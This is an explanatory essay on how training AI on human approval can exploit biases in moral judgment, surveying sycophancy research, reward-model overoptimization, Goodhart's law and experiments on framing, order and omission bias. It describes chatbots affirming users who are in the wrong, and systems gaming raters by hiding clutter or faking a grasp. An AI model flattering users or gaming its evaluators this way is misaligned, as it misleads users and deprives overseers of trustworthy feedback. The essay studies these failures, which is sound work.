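# When Optimizing for Human Benefit Exploits Errors in Human Moral Judgment

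## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Developers often improve an AI system by asking people which of its outputs they like and adjusting it to produce more like them. They can instead use other signs of benefit, such as clicks, return visits or answers to a survey about wellbeing. Most of these signs depend on what people judge to be good, and people sometimes judge wrongly, including about right and wrong. The worry is that the system will drift toward outputs that people approve of by mistake, because these score just as well as outputs that deserve approval.

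Suppose a man keeps his sister waiting for an hour out of spite, which makes her furious, and later asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. Most people would say yes, but the chatbot replies that he did what was right for him. He likes the reply and rates it highly, and the chatbot's developer uses ratings like his to train the next version. Parts of this story are well documented. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases. People in their experiments also rated affirming replies as better. But the study tested models already in public use and did not trace this behavior to training on ratings, which is the step the worry depends on.

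### How ratings shape a system

The man's rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants (here, good advice). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, gives a household example. The owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the designer rewards a robot for minimizing visible clutter, so the robot could earn its reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Visible clutter is a good measure as long as robots only tidy in the ordinary way, but it fails once a system searches widely enough to find the hiding places.

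Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for high-scoring options. A simple example is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies to a question, a scorer grades them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. There is no pressure when n = 1. With n = 100, a kind of reply that the model writes 1% of the time will appear among the candidates about 63% of the time. A habit too rare for anyone to notice can therefore become routine if the scorer grades it highly.

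The scorer is usually a reward model, because people are too slow and expensive to grade every candidate. Human raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to predict which one the raters will choose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes one version as widely used. In it, each reply gets a score r, and the predicted chance that reply A beats reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. If raters tend to choose the reply that takes the user's side, taking the user's side will raise the score.

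In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself to earn a high average score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. A number β sets how much the score counts against the penalty, so it plays the same role as n in best-of-n sampling. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If one reply scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

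An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or selected to make a judge get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with pixel changes too slight for a person to see, which a classifier labels as something else. The same thing happens in games. MIT Technology Review reported that Adam Gleave and colleagues trained stick-figure bots to kick a ball at a goal and to sumo wrestle, then trained a second set of bots that quickly found ways to exploit the first.

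Calling the classifier's answer wrong requires a standard, though. The essay *ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a model trained only on adversarial examples did well on unmodified test cases. This suggests that adversarial examples contain real regularities that people do not see, in which case the classifier's answer is an error only by the human standard. It is much less obvious where the standard comes from when a person is making a moral judgment.

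### Four premises

The worry combines four claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. People's moral judgments err in predictable ways.
2. A system can produce inputs that trigger those errors.
3. Selecting for approval, or for measured benefit, favors such inputs over sound ones.
4. The effect grows with optimization pressure.

If every condition on the list held except the one about growth, there would still be a problem, but it would be no worse in a system that searches a thousand options than in one that searches ten.

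To test the worry, we can define a moral error as a judgment that fails a stated test, such as staying the same when someone describes the same facts in different words. Such errors are surely common, but the premise also requires them to be biased in some direction. If some raters are too lenient and others too severe, a reward model that learns from thousands of them will average out much of the error, and optimization will find no pattern to exploit. Evidence that moral mistakes are random would therefore count against the premise, as would evidence that people catch them after a minute's thought. The bias need not favor one side of a moral question. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may favor whatever view the user has already expressed, in which case the same bias pushes toward opposite answers for two people on opposite sides of a quarrel.

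Whether a system can produce the triggering inputs depends largely on what they are, because selection can only act on what the system already writes some of the time. For any yes-or-no trait of a reply, Shapira and colleagues proved that the shift idealized RLHF produces contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's replies that have the trait. If p is zero, the shift is zero, however large β is. This is no obstacle to plain flattery, since the models in the quarrel study about half the time affirmed people who were in the wrong. It is a more serious obstacle to producing a new and false moral argument that careful people would find convincing. If an experiment found that a model instructed to sway people's moral verdicts by irrelevant means moved them no further than neutral text did, that would be evidence against the premise, though only for models of about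 that strength.

The claim that selection favors such inputs is the easiest to measure directly, but the measurements so far concern facts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, so the reward models favored the correction on most of them. This is mixed evidence for the claim, and there is no reason to think the percentage would be the same for moral questions, where raters have no answer key. The evidence would count clearly against the claim if sound replies outscored flattering ones both on average and among the highest-scoring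 replies, since a strong search picks from the top.

In the same experiment, raising n made the selected reply agree with the user's mistake more often where agreement had the higher average score, and less often where correction did. Optimization pressure strengthens whatever bias the scorer already has, so a stronger optimizer with a sound scorer would make fewer mistakes than a weak one. The premise that moral error grows with optimization would be undermined if the error rate stayed flat or fell as n rose, on cases where the scorer does favor the error. The test has to cover a wide range of n, however. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the shift once pressure is strong, so a reassuring result under light pressure may not last.

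### Errors in the scorer and errors in the rater

Growth under pressure is related to a better-known problem, overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized against the smaller ones, in one test by selecting the highest-scoring of as many as 60,000 answers. As optimization increased, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

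The error in that experiment lies between the small reward model and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out another gap, between the labels people give and what they really intend. The worry about moral judgment is almost entirely about this second gap. Their results show that more data and a larger reward model reduce imitation error, but neither corrects for a rater who sincerely prefers the wrong answer. If the man who kept his sister waiting rates the flattering reply above the honest one, a perfect reward model will reproduce his preference.

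### Facts, self-control and morals

People who discuss these risks often confuse errors of moral judgment with errors of fact and lapses of self-control. The quarrel can illustrate all three. If the man believes that his sister never told him when to arrive, although she did, he has made an error of fact, and her text messages would settle it. If he knows he owes her an apology and intends to call, but spends the evening watching videos instead, his judgment is sound, but he lacks the self-control to follow his own plan. If he has every fact right and no trouble acting on his conclusions, but concludes that an hour's wait was a fair return for some small slight, he has made an error of moral judgment.

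It matters whether an error is moral, factual or a lapse of self-control, because evidence about one kind transfers poorly to the others. A video feed that keeps people up past midnight is good evidence that optimization can exploit weak self-control, but it doesn't show whether the same people would misjudge a question of fairness. A reward model that favors a false quiz answer is evidence about raters who did not know the answer or did not mind that it was false. Errors outside morality are also easier to check. An encyclopedia can correct the quiz answer, and the tired viewer can report the next morning that he meant to sleep. The available checks on a moral verdict are indirect, such as whether it stays consistent when the case is described differently, whether people with no stake in the matter agree, or what the person thinks after hearing the other side.

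Tests designed to catch factual errors can miss moral ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or merits warrant, and most early studies measured it as agreement with explicit claims, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image. In their example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that they did what was right for them. A test that measures agreement would not flag this reply as sycophantic, because it contradicts the user. But the reply still flatters the user, and it talks them out of a moral judgment that may have been correct.

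### Deceiving and merely selecting

The worry about moral judgment doesn't require deliberate deception, in which a system has some representation of the truth and picks an output because it will lead a person away from that truth. Best-of-n sampling generates several replies, scores them and keeps the top one. This process involves no beliefs about the sister or the man, but it will still deliver flattery if flattering replies score well. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. This doesn't require a plan to fool anyone, because some of the hand's movements looked like a grasp to the people giving feedback, and training reinforced those movements.

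Deliberate manipulation is also possible and could be worse, because a system that models its judge can look for weaknesses that blind selection would take a very long time to find. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture such manipulation, since the models they used in 2022 were too weak to attempt it, and they warned that their trends might not hold for systems that could. The two cases also call for different evidence and different remedies. Proof that a model never intends to mislead would rule out deception, but selection could still favor flattering replies.

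### Where the idea comes from

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) made much the same distinction with a thought experiment about people who inspect possible future worlds and choose the one that looks best. A "siren world" is one that a hostile AI has designed to look irresistible while hiding something terrible. A "marketing world" can win a large enough search without a hostile designer, because it is the best at seeming good. One commenter on the post argued that such a search has the wrong target, since it selects for people's approval of a choice when it should select for how good the choice is.

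Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, shifted attention from the AI's search to the people judging its results in two posts dated 13 and 16 December 2018 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect better of human value functions, meaning whatever in people ranks outcomes as better or worse. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could then, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples. In *What does it mean for human values to be vulnerable*, Dai suggests that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possibilities and behave more or less at random outside it. Critics object that a person's values can hardly be wrong about themselves. A man who has been spiteful to his sister falls well within that region,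 so his case tests a more modest idea, that selection can exploit the ordinary biases people already show in familiar situations. Evidence for this idea gives only limited support to Dai's.

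## When is a moral intuition mistaken, and where do mistakes gather?

Wei Dai's critics object that a person's values can hardly be wrong about themselves. This objection would apply to ordinary moral judgments too. Suppose the man who kept his sister waiting thinks an hour's wait was fair. If his values are the standard for what is good from his point of view, then his judgment looks correct by definition, and a chatbot that agrees with him has served him well.

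This objection confuses values with judgments. Someone who values fairness can still misjudge whether a particular act was fair, just as someone who wants to be on time can misread a timetable. The man's judgment on one afternoon is a small part of his moral beliefs, and it may conflict with the rest. Demaree-Cotton (2014) uses such conflicts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* People disagree about which moral claims are true, but anyone who accepts both a claim and its denial has at least one false belief, and we can know this without knowing which belief is false.

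People also seem to expect more consistency in moral judgments than in tastes. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, with no reason for the change, can expect to be called inconsistent.

The objection does rule out calling a judgment mistaken just because it conflicts with a theory the person has never accepted. A fair test has to rely on standards the person already holds.

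### Tests that need no theory of moral truth

The simplest test for a mistaken moral intuition is to describe the same facts in different words and see whether the verdict changes. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. People are more willing to pull the lever when asked about saving the five than when asked about killing the one, although they know in both cases that pulling it means five will live and one will die. Demaree-Cotton compares the wording to the narrator's accent, which also has no bearing on whether pulling the lever is wrong. A person whose verdict would change with the wording is therefore mistaken under at least one of the two wordings.

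This test works only if the descriptions are equivalent, which people can dispute case by case. It also can't detect a mistaken judgment that stays the same under every description, such as that of a slaveholder who approves of slavery however it is described.

Another test is whether people withdraw the verdict when they know more. The man might withdraw his after hearing his sister's side of the story, even if it told him nothing new about the events. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which participants changed a moral belief after reading a compelling counterargument or noticing that the belief clashed with a principle they endorsed. But the new view isn't necessarily better, since a skilled debater can also talk people out of sound judgments. The test is only as reliable as the source of the information and arguments, so it is very weak if that source is the AI system whose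 influence is in question.

We also have to distinguish changes of mind from noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings correlated at r = 0.66. On one dilemma, 10% of participants switched to the opposite side of the scale, and on another, 20% did. Some of these shifts may reflect second thoughts, and some may be noise, which would largely average out across raters.

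Later regret is a biased test of whether a judgment was mistaken, though it has the obvious appeal that the person who made the judgment is the one who takes it back. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, recount an experiment about two investors. Paul considered switching his shares to another company but didn't, while George switched his. Each ended up $1,200 worse off than if he had made the other choice, and participants predicted that George would feel worse. If regret were the measure of a mistake, George's would be bigger than Paul's, though their losses were identical. People also regret only what they find out about. If the sister says nothing and gradually stops calling, the man may never connect this to his judgment.

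The last test is whether people would accept from someone else what they excuse in themselves. The man could imagine a friend who, out of spite, left his own sister waiting. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich made a similar comparison using a dilemma in which a traveler can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. According to Demaree-Cotton, 53% of people without philosophical training said that a traveler named Jim was obligated to shoot, but only 19% said so when the traveler was "you". Professional philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying so for Jim and 36% for "you".

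Demaree-Cotton doubts that the gap is an error. People know things about their own motives, their competence and how they would live with the act afterward that they don't know about Jim. Partiality also seems right in some cases, as when parents put their own children first. And the test can't show that a man is mistaken if he thinks spite is a fair response no matter whose sister is waiting.

### What a realist and an anti-realist would make of the results

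Moral realists think that basic moral facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes toward moral matters, while many anti-realists think that these facts depend on those attitudes. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes one such anti-realist view, constructivism, as holding that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. Facts about etiquette also depend on attitudes. Different attitudes would have produced different facts about which fork to use, so it would be odd to say that our table manners had missed the truth.

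If rewording a dilemma reverses someone's verdict, a realist will say that one of the two verdicts is false and that the faculty behind them is unreliable. A constructivist can agree that something has gone wrong, but will look to the person's other commitments for the correct answer. If those commitments favor neither verdict, there may be no correct answer.

Realists and constructivists differ more over what it shows when someone withdraws a judgment. For the realist, a change of mind after hearing all the facts is evidence of an earlier mistake, but an entire society could reflect carefully and still be wrong. For the constructivist, surviving the right kind of reflection is roughly what makes a judgment correct, so what a withdrawal shows depends on whether the reflection was of that kind. Neither has much reason to treat regret as decisive. The realist asks whether the regret tracks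 real wrongs, and the constructivist asks whether the person would endorse it after thinking about it. On partiality, the realist asks whether being oneself makes a moral difference, while the constructivist asks whether the man's own principles contain an exemption for him. I expect few people's principles explicitly contain one, since most people who say that spite is unfair don't make an exception for their own.

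So the dispute matters most for errors that everyone shares and nobody would give up. In other cases, both sides can call the same verdicts mistaken. They can also agree on the practical problem that anyone who controls the wording has some control over the verdict.

### Wording and order

In the best-known experiment on wording, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a program that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these participants, 72% chose the first program. Another group read that "400 people will die" under the same program, and only 22% chose it.

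*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to measure how much wording affects moral judgment in general. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, where d is the gap between the groups' average answers divided by the spread of individual answers. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would score above a randomly chosen person from the other about 64% of the time, against 50% if wording made no difference. But small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to d = 0.22, which lowers the 64% to about 56%.

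The corrected effect is small, but it has the consistent direction that the worry about optimization requires. How far it applies to moral judgment is less certain. Of the 243 separate effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a close variant, such as one with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of the 2014 review because it asks people which program they favor, and a preference between programs need not be a moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues found a similar effect in scenarios that put no lives at risk (d = 0.43 before correction), but they had only 25 of these.

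The two descriptions also may not mean the same thing. David Mandel has argued that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the sure option really is better in the first version, and it's rational to prefer it there and avoid it in the second. A later experiment with philosophers, which I describe below, is evidence against this explanation.

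Dilemmas about killing and saving show the effect as well. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half their participants a "kill" wording and the other half a "save" wording of the same outcomes, and the wording strongly influenced the answers. The order in which people read the dilemmas mattered in a series built around a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. The groups were small, with 30 people in one order and 29 in the other, according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the experimental literature.

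Later studies of order effects were much larger, and some recruited the people we might expect to do best. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. The dilemmas concerned acts and omissions, harm as a means or a side effect, and moral luck, as when one drunk driver kills someone and another gets home safely. The order of the dilemmas affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree, and it even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward.

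Perhaps the philosophers had answered quickly, or few were experts on these particular puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested both ideas with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated pulling the lever on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 3.2 when this case came first, but 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone kills a person by pushing or dropping them into the trolley's path (d = 0.62). The average for the pushing case changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18).

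Order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among non-philosophers. Half the participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, but their order effects were as large as those of participants who did not have to wait. Order effects were if anything larger among philosophers who specialized in ethics, or who said they already had stable views on the trolley problem, than among other philosophers, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

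The same experiment included versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. People who had just answered a problem with the opposite wording moved toward an even split, but if Mandel were right about "at least", the wording should have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second. Experts who knew the puzzle showed the same pattern, although they should have realized that the numbers were meant exactly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that another rational explanation could be found.

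Two findings are more favorable to philosophers. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the earlier effect on their endorsement of the principle about means and side effects. A newer study tested philosophers and laypeople on moral versions of five familiar biases. In one scenario, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reproduces, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by luring it toward himself, with a fisherman in its path. According to the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, the disease wording influenced philosophers as well as laypeople, but philosophers may have been less susceptible to the other four biases. Expertise may therefore protect against some errors of this kind, but not the ones philosophers have discussed most.

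People can reverse a moral judgment depending on whether they see the options separately or together. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who saw only one of the acts rated the direct killing as worse, while people who saw both side by side rated it as better, presumably because the numbers were easier to compare. The reversal held both when separate groups made the two kinds of judgment and when the same people made both, and the six studies had 719 participants in total. Landy and colleagues did not study reward models, but the raters for those models often compare two replies side by side, while a user sees only one. A reply could therefore win the comparison for reasons the user would never have noticed.

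### Acts and omissions

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and it appears in language models as well as people. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied it with pairs of scenarios that held intentions, motives and consequences constant. In one pair, a tennis player thinks he can win a match only if his opponent falls ill, and he knows that an ingredient in one dish would cause this. He either recommends the dish or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, and those who did also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

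This finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt, a preregistered experiment with 313 people, which succeeded with differences of d = 0.45 or more. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 on a scale much like d, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77 and some sign of publication bias. Effects were stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

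It is harder to settle whether treating acts and omissions differently is a bias. The redescription test doesn't directly apply, because an act and an omission are not two descriptions of the same event. Many people would defend the distinction after thinking about it. We can't use regret to settle the question, because people already expect to regret actions more than omissions, so a test based on regret would build in the tendency it was meant to check.

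There are two better arguments that something has gone wrong. The first is that people apply the distinction between acts and omissions inconsistently. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton discusses, 80% of participants judged an act worse than an omission when they read about the omission first, but only 50% did when they read about the act first. The second is that the distinction sometimes works against what a person plainly wants. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that a flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent it but could itself kill some. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, and the average limit in this group was about 5. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000 leaves the child more likely to die, which is a mistake by the parent's own standard if the parent most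 wants the child to live.

### Large numbers and single victims

Scope neglect means giving too little weight to how many people or animals a problem affects. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Taken at face value, these answers imply that people put almost no value on saving another 180,000 birds.

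Critics, including the economist Michael Hanemann, objected to the method. The researchers had approached people in shopping malls and told them what share of the bird population was at risk. The shares ranged from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so anyone who cared about the population's survival had been told that all three problems were minor. Other surveys of this type have often found that people offer more money for larger benefits, though seldom in proportion. The bird study is therefore weak evidence that people are completely indifferent to number. It also measured what people would pay, and someone can think that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000 without having more money to spend on preventing them.

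The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one particular person more than a larger group known only through statistics. In a famous experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while people who read figures about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. But a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) put the average effect at only r = 0.05, and Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no effect when they repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 participants.

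Research on disgust has had a similar history. Several early experiments seemed to show that a foul smell or an unpleasant film made people's moral judgments harsher. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a slight effect (d = 0.11), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias (d = −0.01). A fifteen-year-old textbook's list of moral biases would be a poor guide to what an optimizer could exploit today.

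### Why unfamiliar cases should be worse

A blind spot is a class of cases in which people's moral judgments err in a predictable direction without their noticing. Several authors have argued that we should expect blind spots in cases outside ordinary experience. Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*, starts from the idea that people rely on moral rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire. "Punish betrayal" is a sensible rule among friends and colleagues, but people seem to apply it to machines too, and will turn down the safer of two airbags if it has a tiny chance of killing them itself.

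Joshua Greene (2014) argues more generally in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* that our quick moral reactions can come only from evolution, culture and personal experience. If none of these has equipped us for some kind of problem, it would take a miracle for our reactions to it to be reliable. Greene concludes that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning when a moral problem is unfamiliar in this sense. A lifetime inside a machine that supplies pleasant experiences would be one such problem.

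Part of this reasoning is a type of evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad explain these arguments with a story adapted from Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. A debunking argument claims that natural selection shaped our moral attitudes in a similar way, favoring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Local versions challenge particular attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. Global versions, such as Joyce's and Sharon Street's, challenge all of morality. Only local versions can help us locate blind spots, because global ones cast the same doubt on every moral judgment.

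In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that professional intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet these conditions, but stock pickers mostly don't. People in both groups feel sure of themselves, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable.

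Moral philosophers have considered the trolley problem dozens of times, so it is familiar to them, but nobody has ever told them whether their answers were right. If feedback is what matters, we should expect the order in which they see cases to affect their judgments, as it does. Family quarrels fall somewhere in between. Everyone has had plenty of practice with them, and an angry sister does provide feedback, but she has a stake in the quarrel and a stubborn brother can ignore her.

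Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, however. Pushing a stranger in front of a trolley is at least as strange as pulling a lever, yet verdicts on pushing are much more stable. The lever case seems to differ because people find it a close call. Demaree-Cotton notes that, outside morality, framing effects shrink or vanish when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, and predicts the same for everyday moral questions on which people have firm opinions. If this prediction is right, mistakes will gather where people are torn, whether or not the case is unfamiliar.

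### How much of ordinary judgment survives

Peter Railton (2014), in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, offers a more favorable account of intuition. On his view, the emotional system is good at learning. Over many years it builds a model of people and situations and uses it to anticipate harm, much as an experienced driver slows down before being able to say why. The reluctance to push the stranger might then reflect real knowledge about what sort of person would do so, and whether we could trust them afterward. If so, some of what looks like bias is competence that people can't put into words. This account fits familiar situations, where people learn from the results of their actions. It gives less reason to trust intuition about problems that give people nothing to learn from, so Railton and Greene disagree more about how much of morality is unfamiliar than about what to do when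 it is.

Demaree-Cotton replies that framing leaves most moral judgments unchanged. If 88% of people give a certain verdict in one order and 66% in the other, then order made the difference for 22%, and the other 78% would have answered the same either way. Across the studies that found a significant effect, an average of about 80% of judgments were unaffected, with a range of 60% to 96%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably reliable enough for a judgment to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it, and adds that experimenters tend to choose hard dilemmas, where framing should be strongest.

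McDonald and colleagues reject the calculation. The difference between two groups shows only the net change, so it misses changes that cancel out. If a new wording turned 30 people in 100 against an act and 8 in favor of it, the groups would differ by 22 points although 38 people had changed their verdict. The 20% figure is better read as a minimum for the studies it covers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, raise a related objection to relying on separate groups. They tested the same people under both versions of four framing effects and concluded that this strengthened the existing evidence. Counting verdicts can also miss changes in how strongly people hold them. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, treats such changes as a problem even when the verdicts stay the same. A reward model learns from degrees of preference, so it could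 pick up these changes too.

Real situations may also contain several frames at once, a difficulty that Demaree-Cotton raises but leaves open. If three features of a description each had an independent 20% chance of deciding someone's verdict, the chance that at least one would decide it is 49%. No one had tested whether frames combine this way. But whoever writes the description can vary wording, order and emphasis together, so the share of verdicts that survive one change at a time probably overstates how reliable our judgments are.

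The most serious reply is that discrediting intuition may leave us with nothing reliable to correct it with. If evolution discredits our quick reactions, it presumably also shaped the considered judgments we would use to overrule them. Dale and Saad report that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they overgeneralize, and that when an argument threatens most of what we believe, it can be more reasonable to give up the argument. The experiments raise a milder version of this problem, since order influenced philosophers' principles in the 2012 study and enforced reflection made no difference in the 2015 one. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* is more encouraging, as it discusses a study where framing did not affect people's views about which features of a case matter morally. Someone can be unsure whether to pull the lever and still be quite sure that the wording of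 the question shouldn't decide it. The redescription test requires only that second judgment, so I think it survives the objection even if most moral theories don't.

The errors differ a good deal in how well they have held up:

| Error | Inputs that trigger it | How well it replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Wording effects | The same outcome told as lives saved or lives lost | Well, but it is small after correction (d = 0.22, McDonald and colleagues) and most tests use the disease problem |
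| Order effects | A repugnant case placed before a borderline one | Well for the trolley lever (d = 0.62, Schwitzgebel and Cushman); weak or absent for some other dilemmas |
| Reversal between single and paired judgment | Two acts shown side by side instead of one at a time | Six consistent studies, all by Landy and colleagues |
| Omission bias | Equal harm through action or inaction | Fairly well, with one successful direct replication and a pooled effect of 0.45 (Yeung and colleagues) |
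| Different standards for self and others | "You" in place of a named stranger | Found more than once, but in opposite directions for philosophers and laypeople; may not be an error |
| Scope neglect | Large numbers with little sense of scale | Weak response to number is common; complete indifference is disputed |
| Identifiable victim effect | One named person instead of statistics | Poorly, with a tiny pooled effect and a failed large replication |
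| Disgust | A foul smell or unpleasant film during the judgment | No effect after correction (Landy and Goodwin) |

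## Why would selecting for approval also select for mistakes?

Most of the moral errors that replicate well are modest in size or show up mainly when people are torn. But a system that searches for highly rated replies will trigger these errors more often than one that picks replies at random, because a reply can earn a high rating either by being good or by being overrated.

### Splitting a score into value and error

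The value people judge a reply to have (U) is its true value (V) plus the error in their judgment (E), so U = V + E. "True value" can mean the value the rater would assign in a judgment that passed tests such as redescription, so the argument doesn't depend on moral realism. The flattering reply to the man who kept his sister waiting has a low V, but a large E gives it a high U.

Suppose that V and E each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and that knowing one tells us nothing about the other. The best estimate of V from U is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(E). The expected true value of a reply that scores u is therefore

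u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

The rest of the score is error. If true value and error both have a variance of 1, each accounts on average for half of any score. The top-scoring reply out of 10 then has an average true value of 1.09, the top one out of 100 has 1.77, and the top one out of 1,000 has 2.29. The average error is just as large in each case, so selecting for approval selects for both mistakes and quality. The user still gets a better reply from a longer search, but the gains shrink. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds about 0.7, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5.

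Gao and colleagues derive the same formula. They point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, true value would always rise with the judged score, so any fall in true value must have another cause.

### Goodhart's law

When people start aiming for a measure, it tends to stop measuring well. This is Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that the name covers.

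Regressional Goodhart is the shrinkage we have just derived, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. The paper calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount for it. However, giving every reply the same discount doesn't change the ranking, so the same reply still wins.

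In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their limits. Similarly, a rater's intuitions might work well for family quarrels but be unreliable for a kind of case that nobody has met before.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything more. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals, and includes deliberate manipulation. Best-of-n sampling involves neither because it only chooses among replies a model has already written, so the regressional and extremal varieties matter most here.

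### When high scores come almost wholly from error

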